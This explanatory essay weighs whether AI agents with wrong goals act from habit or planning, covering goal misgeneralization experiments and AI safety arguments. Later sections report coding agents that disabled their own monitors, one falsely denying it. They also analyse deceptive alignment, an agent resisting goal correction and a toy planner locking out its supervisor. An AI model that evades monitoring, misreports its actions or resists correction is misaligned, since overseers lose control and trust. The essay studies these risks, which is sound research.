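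Even then, the control isn't conclusive. Reading about thousands of rewards may affect a model differently from receiving them, for reasons unrelated to habit. Training might also strengthen a character that the model knows from fiction, such as someone stubbornly set in their ways, and comparing the model with a copy that was only told about the rewards wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Schulz and Scheuber suggest repeating the protocol on an agent that has never learned from language and so has no such character to draw on.

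They put most weight on silencing part of the agent's network. This doesn't change the text the agent reads, so a change in its behaviour can't come from a change in what it has read. Silencing is therefore the most informative part of the experiment, but also the hardest. The simpler controls are rare too. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and none of those on machines trained on text had used a forecast or a told copy.

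### Devaluation in agents built to have habits

Researchers have run devaluation tests on simpler agents that they designed to explain animal behaviour. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an animal that values an action by looking a few steps ahead and then adding a stored value for everything later:

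$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx \sum_{\tau=0}^{D} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau} + \gamma^{D+1} V(s_{t+D+1})$$

The sum contains the rewards $r$ that the world model predicts over the next steps, up to depth $D$. $V$ is the stored value of the situation after those steps, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Okitsu and Sakai had a simulated animal press a lever for food in 1 to 40 sessions of 30 minutes each. They then changed the food's value from 1 to −1 and tested the animal for five minutes. In another version, they stopped all learning after training and tested the animal both with and without the devaluation. In both versions, devaluation had less effect after longer training. The animal's world model becomes accurate within a few sessions, but its stored value takes many more, so the stored value's share of the total grows with training.

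This agent has no separate habit system and no mechanism that switches control between systems. An AI agent might likewise become less sensitive to outcomes without having a separate pathway from cue to response. Researchers would then have to remove one term from the calculation it uses to plan in order to turn off its "habit".

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, tested the maze agent from the OIST article, a neural network with a habitual and a goal-directed system built in. Each system proposes what to do, with some uncertainty $\sigma$, and the agent mixes the two proposals. The habit's share is

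$$\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{habit}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{habit}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{goal}}^2}$$

For example, if the habit's uncertainty is 0.5 and the goal-directed system's is 1, the habit gets 80% of the weight. Practice makes the habit more certain, which gives it more influence.

The agent learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which gave a larger reward than the right one. The experimenters trained 50 agents for each of 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps. They then removed the reward from the left exit, gave the agents an image of the right exit as their new goal, and looked at the first two trials after the change. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps clearly shifted to the right exit, while those trained for longer shifted less. Some set off to the left and then turned around.

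Both experiments test the desire condition, because they change an outcome's value and check whether the agent's actions change with it. But the designers built stored values or habits into these agents, so the results show that such designs can reproduce the effect of overtraining on rats, not that ordinary training would produce it in a language model. Han and colleagues also let their agent keep learning during the test. But its two systems are separate parts, so it would be a good subject for the silencing experiment.

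### Language models in the two-step task

Researchers have also given language models the two-step task, a test used with animals and humans. In this task, a planner switches its first choice after a rare transition leads to a reward. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz turned the task into a text game for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-3 chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, reached the chosen planet 70% of the time, and then traded with an alien for treasure or junk.

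Across 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same spaceship again after finding treasure on the planet it hadn't chosen ($p < 0.001$), and more likely to do so after finding junk there ($p = 0.01$). A planner would behave this way, and Schulz and Scheuber cite the result as evidence that language models are capable of goal-directed learning.

The result is evidence only about the belief condition, since treasure never loses its value, and even there the evidence is weak. Each spaceship carried the name of its usual destination, so GPT-3 could have looked like a planner by naming the planet where it had last found treasure. Akam and colleagues showed that this kind of fixed rule can pass for planning. GPT-3's training data may also have included descriptions of the task, which was already more than ten years old. Binz and Schulz raise this concern about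 the written puzzles in their study, where GPT-3 solved a famous puzzle about turning over cards but failed when they listed the same cards in a different order.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the two-step task to 35 later models. Larger models planned more by the task's standard measure, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. In five of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning before each choice raised the planning measure by 65%, and asking the model to identify the general principles first raised it by 119%. The same model can therefore look more or less like a planner depending on the prompt. A devaluation test should compare immediate answers with answers after reasoning, because a habit might appear only in the immediate ones.

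These models are now several generations old, and some newer work with the task doesn't test planning in the model itself. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, uses the task with models fine-tuned on people's choices. Such a model may plan more or less than it otherwise would because it is imitating those people.

### Slow to change after losses

A more recent experiment meets neither condition, though it resembles a test for habits. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three language models choose repeatedly between two planets. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. At first, one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. The odds later became equal or reversed, either in a fixed order or at random. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each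 arrangement and had to answer with a single letter.

All three models nearly always repeated a winning choice, but they switched planets less often than people did after a loss. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched after about 4% of its losses, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 after 21% to 24%, and people after about 50%. Yet when the odds changed at random, Gemini won 136 trials on average, almost as many as the 137 people won. Choosing the same planet again after a loss is often sensible when even the better planet loses one time in five.

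Wang and colleagues also report that after the odds changed, DeepSeek kept choosing the formerly better planet for an average of 20 trials in the fixed order and 27 in the random one. These figures are hard to interpret because no set of odds lasted more than 16 trials. The count must therefore sometimes have continued after the odds had changed again, possibly back in favour of the planet DeepSeek was still choosing.

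The experiment doesn't test the desire condition, because the coins kept their value throughout. It doesn't test the belief condition either, because the models saw the result of every choice, and an agent with only stored values would also learn to switch planets from those results. Slow switching could reflect habit, caution or a poor estimate of the odds.

Contingency degradation would test the belief condition better. In the game with the doors, the experimenters could keep giving the agent copper when it opens red doors, but also give it copper equally often when it leaves them shut. An agent that opened red doors because it believed this brought more copper should then stop opening them.

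### Effort towards a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" to mean how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal in its instructions. They calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random pairs reach 15 cm, its abilities would allow 17 cm and it builds 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

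To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In some tasks the models had to measure the blocks with an inaccurate tool, which they could use as often as they liked. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block only once before building its towers.

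The main tests by Everitt and colleagues meet neither condition, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. A model could measure every block five times and stack the tallest two as a fixed routine, without considering what the tower is worth. The researchers acknowledge that counting measurements doesn't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour, because models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

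Later studies come closer to testing the belief condition by looking inside the model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that models moving through simple grid worlds often represented relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. When the experimenters gave a model the opening of its reasoning from a different decision, its action tended to follow that reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when the grid changed without becoming harder, but irrelevant cues resembling a goal affected its behaviour. Neither study tested how an agent behaved after its goal was made worthless.

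One of Everitt and colleagues' side experiments comes closest to such a test. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and it built worse towers, especially with five blocks. This resembles telling an agent that an outcome has lost its value. However, the experiment had no second outcome that kept its value, so the model could have been making less effort in general, as a rat presses a lever less when it feels ill. The model may also have been imitating a discouraged person. Adams and Dickinson dealt with the first problem in 1981 by giving their control rats an aversion to a different food, and an experiment with copper and silver tokens could provide the same control for a language model.

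## When trained agents pursue the wrong goal, are they planning?

The experiments that established goal misgeneralization changed where a reward was, but not what any outcome was worth to the agent. An agent that runs reliably to the wrong place might be planning to get there or repeating what worked in training.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes the founding demonstration, which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many to memorise one by one. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random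 place.

The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across ten training runs.

An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so the result needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared an agent trained in the same way with a script that only moves or jumps to the right. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

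When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much less likely to run past it.

### A goal of reaching the end, or a habit of moving right?

The agent might have learned to value the end of the level and choose actions that lead there. Or it might have learned to move right whatever is on the screen, and to respond skillfully to each kind of obstacle. Moving the coin can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither involves the coin.

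Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents were trying to reach the wall at the end by making it permeable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The network's two outputs are an actor, which chooses the agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but only the actor controls what the agent does. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Yet the actor ran past that spot. At least at that point, the agent was not choosing the action with the best stored value, and its behaviour looks more like a bare tendency to act.

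The agent could still have been planning to get as far right as possible. The table shows what each explanation predicts for several changes to the game. Langosco and colleagues made only the first two changes.

| Change to the level | Planning to reach the end | Planning to get as far right as possible | Habit of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves | Runs past it | Runs past it | Runs past it |
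| The end wall becomes permeable | Stops or comes back | Carries on | Carries on |
| The way forward starts with a detour to the left | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Gets stuck |
| Arriving at the far right becomes harmful, and the agent learns this separately | Stops going there | Stops going there | Keeps going |

The last change, outcome devaluation, best separates goal-directed behavior from habit. A detour is less decisive, because a planner might fail to find it and a habitual agent might have learned a response to dead ends.

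Devaluing the end of a level would require further training, because these agents see one image at a time and have no memory. As in the proposed test with copper and silver tokens, the agents would have to start right beside the outcome during that training, and a second kind of ending would have to keep its value.

The maze experiment gives a stronger hint of planning than CoinRun does. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The mazes were new and full of turns, so a fixed tendency to move up and right would not have been enough. The network must have computed something about the layout, but it could have done so without comparing possible futures. To show that a network was planning in Sokoban, researchers had to find its plans and alter them. Langosco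 and colleagues ran no such test, and they state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle whether these agents are planning either. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. In a small grid world, they generated paths that went straight to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. But the devices in this comparison could observe only what kind of square was directly in front of them. A habit that stored the direction to the old goal location for every square would have produced the same paths, and the method would have classified it as an agent with a goal.

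### Keys that open nothing

In another of their experiments, the agent collects keys and opens chests in a maze. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in a corner of the screen to show what it was carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

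This comes closer to a devaluation test than moving the coin does. Suppose a maze has ten keys and five chests. Once the agent has five keys, a sixth is useless, and the screen shows everything the agent needs to work this out. An agent planning to open chests would stop collecting keys, while one with a stored value for keys would continue, because every key had led to a chest in training. The result is therefore evidence against planning to open chests, but it is consistent with planning to collect keys for their own sake.

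The attempts to reach the displayed keys are harder to explain as planning, because no route in the maze leads to them. A planner with a wrong world model could make this mistake, but simple attraction to anything that looks like a key explains it more directly. Robinson and Berridge's rats did something similar when they gnawed a metal lever that signalled salt.

*Goal Misgeneralization* includes another case in which an object stops being useful. An agent is rewarded for collecting apples and can pick up shields, which protect it from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In longer test episodes, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not keep collecting shields this way, and picked them up about as often as an agent moving at random.

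The longer training appeared to make the agents sensitive to what a shield was worth, but they had met mazes without monsters many times and could have learned a separate response for them. A rat in a devaluation test, by contrast, has never pressed the lever while disliking the food. To show that an agent is using the shield's current value, experimenters would have to make shields useless in a way the agent had not met in training.

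### Which objects do agents prefer?

If an agent has goals of its own, its choices between things it was never trained on should at least be consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each training maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross, in a random place. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step.

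The objects combined three colours with four shapes, which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one for each of the eight red and black objects, which gave another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted three million steps.

The researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes. Training had never required the agent to choose between two rewarded objects, so its choices could easily have been erratic.

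To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If A is 200 points ahead of B, the agent should choose A over B about 76% of the time. If B is also 200 points ahead of C, the agent should choose A over C about 91% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

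They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This figure comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.)

Agents usually generalised more by shape than by colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, while black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Preferring shape is a known bias of this type of network, but it isn't universal. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it followed colour and chose the gem 89% of the time.

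### Goals that survive later training

The agents trained in two stages kept some preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

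Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by theories of animal conditioning. In its simplest form, an object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target. If both features are equally easy to learn, each one gains half of what is missing:

$$\text{gain per feature} = \frac{\text{target} - v}{2}$$

Suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then worth 1 because it is red, which is 1 short of the target. Training on the red cross adds 0.5 each to red and cross and leaves diamond unchanged.

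| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The example reproduces the main findings, including the effect of changing the order of two goals that share a feature. The full model also lets features gain value at different rates and lets training on one feature change the value of another. In the fitted version, crosses gain value more than five times as fast as black.

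The Rescorla–Wagner model, published in 1972, gives much the same account of how animals learn that a signal predicts food. How much an animal learns depends on the difference between the food it gets and the food it already expects from all the signals present. If a light already predicts food perfectly, an animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and it matches what happened to the cross after training on the red diamond.

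The model used only an agent's training history to predict which object it would prefer, and was right in 79% or 88% of cases, depending on how Brown and Young counted mazes where the agent reached neither object. It did much better than a version that considered only the last stage of training, but only slightly better than one that ignored the order of the stages, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so the pattern may not hold for other systems.

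Early goals can persist for a different reason than habits do. An overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food even after the food has become disgusting. The agents kept going to blue diamonds after training that contained none, so nothing had taught them that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward. In the model, the value of diamonds stays the same because nothing changes it. A later stage that punished the agent for reaching blue diamonds would be a fairer comparison with the animal experiments.

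### Why consistent preferences don't show planning

An agent can have consistent preferences without predicting anything. Suppose it moves toward whatever it can see, with a strength of 3 for crosses, 2 for diamonds and 1 for rings. It will choose crosses over diamonds and rings, and diamonds over rings, just as a planner with the same values would. Elo scores summarise only the agent's choices, so they can't show whether it plans.

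The success of a conditioning model also does not show that the agents act from habit. The model describes how features gain value, and a planner could use those values to choose which object to plan a route to. Rats, for example, have both conditioned reactions and goal-directed control.

The preference test changes which objects the agent can reach, but not the value each object acquired in training. To test for planning, experimenters would have to change what happens when an agent reaches, say, a red cross, and then see whether it still heads toward one from the other side of a maze. They would also need to change where paths lead, to rule out an agent that relies on stored predictions.

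### Training on the levels that reveal the wrong goal

Whether or not an agent plans, its developers can try to stop it learning the wrong goal. This is difficult because a wrong goal may barely reduce its reward during training. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and the reward for each maze is at most 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average, which training can easily fail to correct.

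Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have the training process look for the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. They call this shortfall regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible result on the level} - \text{agent's result}$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere and the agent never reaches it, its regret can be as high as 1. A second process, the adversary, picks levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. It uses average regret instead of low reward because an unsolvable level gives low reward but no regret.

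Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its result on any mixture of the levels is within that same margin of the best possible. Standard training does not guarantee this when revealing levels are rare enough.

They tested the idea on three tasks: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. For standard training to work, about 10% of levels had to be revealing ones in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every version of the regret method worked at 1%. The best version worked in all three tasks at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

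That version was given the exact best possible result for each level, which developers would not usually have. A more realistic version estimated it from the best result the agent had achieved on that level. In keys and chests, one such method did worse than standard training. The agent rarely scored high on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible result and overlooked the levels that mattered. If training contained no revealing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create them.

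The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without one in CoinRun. Their agent explored levels where the coin had been moved, received no reward there, and produced two candidate goals. After a person chose the correct goal and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

These methods can correct an agent's goal without turning a habit into a plan, so success on the test levels doesn't show whether the agent plans its route to the cheese.

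### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Outside the laboratory, the two explanations are even harder to separate. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents coding inside the company weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told earlier not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to switch off security alerts. The other removed a monitor while making a program match an existing program, then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor.

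The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

An agent might apply "don't send messages" to security alerts because training had rewarded it for obeying such instructions. If it did this without predicting what would happen once the alerts stopped, that would resemble a habit. If it instead switched the alerts off because it predicted they would expose its behaviour, that would be planning toward a goal nobody intended. Over-persistence could also involve planning. An agent set on finishing its task might work out that the monitor was blocking its progress and remove it, without aiming to avoid oversight.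 OpenAI's two explanations therefore don't correspond neatly to habit and planning.

The agent's false denial looks like an attempt to hide what it had done, but it could also have been the kind of report that usually follows a completed task. The agent's reasoning about the safeguards doesn't settle the matter either, because a sensible explanation may not be what controls a model's behaviour.

Experimenters could learn more from a controlled comparison. They could give copies of the agent the same job and instructions, but for some copies replace the monitor with a component unrelated to oversight. If the agents removed both components equally often, they would probably be applying the instructions too broadly. If they removed the monitor more often, its function must have influenced them. To find out whether they were planning, the experimenters could then tell some copies that the monitor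 no longer reported to anyone. An agent that removed monitors to avoid detection should have less reason to remove that one, provided it believed what it was told. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

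## Is a planning agent with the wrong goal more dangerous than a habit-driven one?

Planning helps an agent get past obstacles to a wrong goal, while a habit-driven agent keeps acting the same way even after the goal has become worthless. Which is more harmful depends on whether people are trying to block the agent or correct it, and on whether the agent can anticipate what they will do.

### Why planning could be worse

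The argument that planning makes a wrong goal more dangerous comes mainly from Hubinger and colleagues and from Byrnes. It has five premises:

1. As Hubinger and colleagues argue, a planner can adapt its actions as soon as it meets a new situation, while a stored response stays the same until somebody retrains it.
2. They also expect a planner with the wrong goal to keep pursuing that goal in new situations, because it calculates its actions from the goal.
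3. Byrnes argues that a good planner prepares for obstacles, and that people who might switch it off or edit it are an obstacle like any other.
4. Getting past them is worth the trouble if the agent cares what the world will be like later, and Byrnes thinks any very capable agent will.
5. A change to the agent's desires would also keep it from its goal, so Byrnes expects it to resist such changes by default.

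Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to reach is on the floor, so the robot keeps the floor clean. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Another of their robots has the goal of sweeping dusty floors as often as it can, so it scatters the dust it has collected and sweeps it up again. A robot with only a habit of vacuuming dusty floors would leave the plant alone, unless the soil looked like a dusty floor.

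In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes compares a planner that prepares for its programmers' intervention to a person who packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. Developers now fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing its reward or its training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail catastrophically, once an agent can make plans that survive the intervention. Such an agent might hide the problem while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise warns that even innocuous-seeming goals can lead an agent to seek power and protect itself. AI safety writers call this instrumental convergence, because some of the same means are useful for very different goals.

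Byrnes traces an agent's self-protection to preferences about the future, especially the future weeks or months away, because the benefits of protecting itself now come later. An agent that only wants to finish the maze it is in has no reason to care about next week's update, however well it plans.

Developers could therefore try to build agents without long-term goals. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because such agents would get little done and lose out to agents from less careful companies. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange motivations are a problem in a system that optimises very hard for long-term results, but argues that we don't need to build such systems, especially at intermediate levels of capability. The two positions overlap, since Byrnes also points out that people care about more than future results, and that societies of such people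 still developed science and a global economy.

### A toy case with a wall and a supervisor

A toy case with invented numbers shows what planning adds. An agent has learned to value reaching a wall, which nobody intended. Arriving is worth $V = 1$ to it. On the way, there is a chance of $p = 0.3$ that a supervisor stops it. It can first lock the supervisor out, which always works and costs it $c = 0.05$. Its two options are worth

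$$\text{go directly} = (1-p)V = 0.7$$

$$\text{lock the supervisor out, then go} = V - c = 0.95$$

The planner locks the supervisor out. A habit-driven agent that simply moves toward the wall, as the CoinRun agents may have done, has no response to the supervisor if it never encountered one in training. The supervisor stops it about three times in ten.

Locking the supervisor out pays whenever $pV > c$. The table shows how the choice changes with each of these quantities.

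| Situation | Go directly | Lock out first | Planner | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 0.70 | 0.95 | Locks the supervisor out | Goes directly |
| The supervisor stops only 3 runs in 100 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Goes directly | Goes directly |
| The lock costs 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Goes directly | Goes directly |
| The wall is worth 0 | 0 | −0.05 | Stays put | Goes directly |

The planner has more reason to interfere with an effective supervisor than with one who rarely steps in. Good security removes that reason. If the lock adds a penalty of 0.4 for interfering, the planner does not interfere, and the supervisor stops it as often as it stops the habit-driven agent.

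In the last row, the planner gains nothing by going to the wall, so it stays where it is if moving carries any penalty. The habit-driven agent still goes, because its choice doesn't depend on the wall's value.

Suppose each agent makes 100 runs and does the same amount of harm each time it reaches the wall. Without correction, the planner reaches the wall 100 times and the habit-driven agent about 70. If somebody reduces the wall's value to 0 after 50 runs, the planner reaches it 50 times and the habit-driven agent still reaches it about 70 times. The planner therefore does less harm if the correction comes before about run 70. This leaves out the harm of locking out the supervisor, which could be much worse than anything that happens at the wall if the supervisor was also watching other agents.

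### A correction that the agent can foresee

So far the planner has not predicted the correction. Suppose it does. If its goal covers only the current run, this makes no difference. But if its goal is to reach the wall as often as possible, it will lose the last 50 runs to the correction. It judges those runs by its current values, not the ones it will have afterwards, so each is worth 0.95 and preventing the correction is worth 47.5. The planner could therefore justify far more effort to prevent the correction than to deal with the supervisor.

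Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent prevents the correction by behaving well. Its developers want it to go to corner A of a small grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. There are five rounds, and the developers can change its goal only during the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal and it reaches B just once. It does best by pretending to share their goal and going to A twice, because they then leave its goal alone and it can go to B in the remaining three rounds.

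A planning agent with the wrong goal may behave well during training so that developers don't change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and they think it requires the agent to have a goal that extends beyond the next update, to know what training rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end. An agent that acts purely from habit has no goal to protect, so developers can retrain it without resistance. This is a large practical advantage, and it would remain even if habits were otherwise just as harmful.

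Byrnes makes the same point about desires in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which compares reward training to a small demon that keeps editing the planner's desires to match the reward. A planner that finds out about this editing will by default have a reason to sabotage it. People do milder versions of this. *My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) mentions people who leave their phone across the room so that they won't be tempted to check Facebook. They are changing their future rewards to protect their current goal.

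A later essay by Byrnes, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), gives the example of refusing to try cigarettes for fear of coming to want them. An AI agent could similarly avoid any situation in which reward would change its desires. It might also change its own learning rate, which is far easier than altering a human brain by surgery. Whether this is bad depends on the agent's desires, since it could protect a good goal from corruption in the same way.

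Byrnes treats this resistance as a strong default but not a certainty. Someone working on a long disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and few would mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate. An agent could have other desires that lead it to accept correction, or even seek it. Designers would like to build such an agent, but Byrnes doesn't think anyone yet knows how.

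### Why habit could be worse

A planner with the wrong goal at least stops when its actions no longer achieve anything it values, whereas a habit-driven agent carries on until somebody retrains it.

*EVOKE* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model agent showed something close to habit-driven behavior. The experimenters built 812 pairs of decisions from 134 games that the agent had never seen. The two decisions in each pair had the same situation, history and available actions but different goals, and no action made progress toward both goals. The agent chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, though random choice would have succeeded in 0.3%. In more than half of its errors, it followed the context and ignored the goal it had been given, choosing the action that was right for the other goal.

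Training on varied goals more than doubled the share of pairs the agent got right. With the full method, only 6.4% of decisions were errors of this kind. The test changed the agent's goal rather than the value of an outcome, so it isn't a devaluation test. But an agent that overlooks its stated goal will probably overlook a correction to that goal too. Other current agents may do better or worse, since *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) found that models differ in how rigidly they keep to a routine after conditions change.

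Habits can also do harm through speed and repetition. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has learned to approve anything with a familiar letterhead, and a fraudster copies one. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices an hour and 1% of them are fraudulent, it pays 20 fraudulent invoices an hour until somebody notices. A thousand copies of the agent would pay 20,000 an hour, because they have the same weights and respond to the same letterhead.

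This example is a weaker argument against habits in particular than it looks. A planner whose goal was to clear the queue would pay the fraudster too, and a planner would avoid the bad payments only if they got in the way of its own goal. People can also copy planners just as easily. Hubinger and colleagues repeat a scenario from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which many deceptive systems turn against their training at the same time, after people have come to depend on them too much to recover. The habit-driven agent is also easier to catch, because it makes the same mistake every time and does nothing to hide it.

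Correcting a planner's beliefs does not always make it safer, either. Hubinger and colleagues describe one robot that aims to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Once it learns the truth, it has no reason to clean and may look for a way to actually destroy things. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a hypothetical agent that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, until a philosophy book changes its view of which things have minds. It then applies its old values to this new view and no longer values human lives above those of ants.

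### Habits that look ahead

The habit-driven agent in the toy case ignores the supervisor because its training never included one. If training had included both the supervisor and the lock, the agent would sometimes have used the lock by chance, reached the wall and received its reward. The temporal-difference update, which passes value back from each step to the one before, would eventually have given the lock a stored value of 0.95 and the direct route 0.7. The agent would then lock the supervisor out every time without predicting anything.

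An agent acting from habit can therefore accept a small loss now for a larger gain later if training rewarded the whole sequence, and an observer would find it hard to tell the habit from a plan. In some ways the habit is worse, because the agent goes on locking the supervisor out even if the wall becomes worthless, when a planner would leave the supervisor alone.

Training can reward evasion without anyone intending it. Byrnes describes an agent in a laboratory that sometimes breaks rules without getting caught. Its reward depends only on behaviour that people can see, so nothing discourages the hidden violations. The successful ones strengthen its tendency to break rules. Byrnes is describing a planner, but reward would strengthen a habit in much the same way.

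A far-sighted habit is still limited to the kinds of situation that training covered. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why this matters more as an agent's tasks become more varied. They measure how much work goes into finding a good response in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. If training supplies $P$ bits in total, and building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits to every decision uses up $f(x)$ of them, the amount available in each of $N$ different situations is

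$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure uses 500 of them. The remaining bits are divided evenly among situations, and search adds 10 bits in each one. With 10 situations, an agent without search gets 100 bits for each, while one with search gets $50 + 10 = 60$. With 100 situations, the agent without search gets 10 bits for each and the one with search gets $5 + 10 = 15$. The agent with search gets more bits per situation once there are more than 50 situations.

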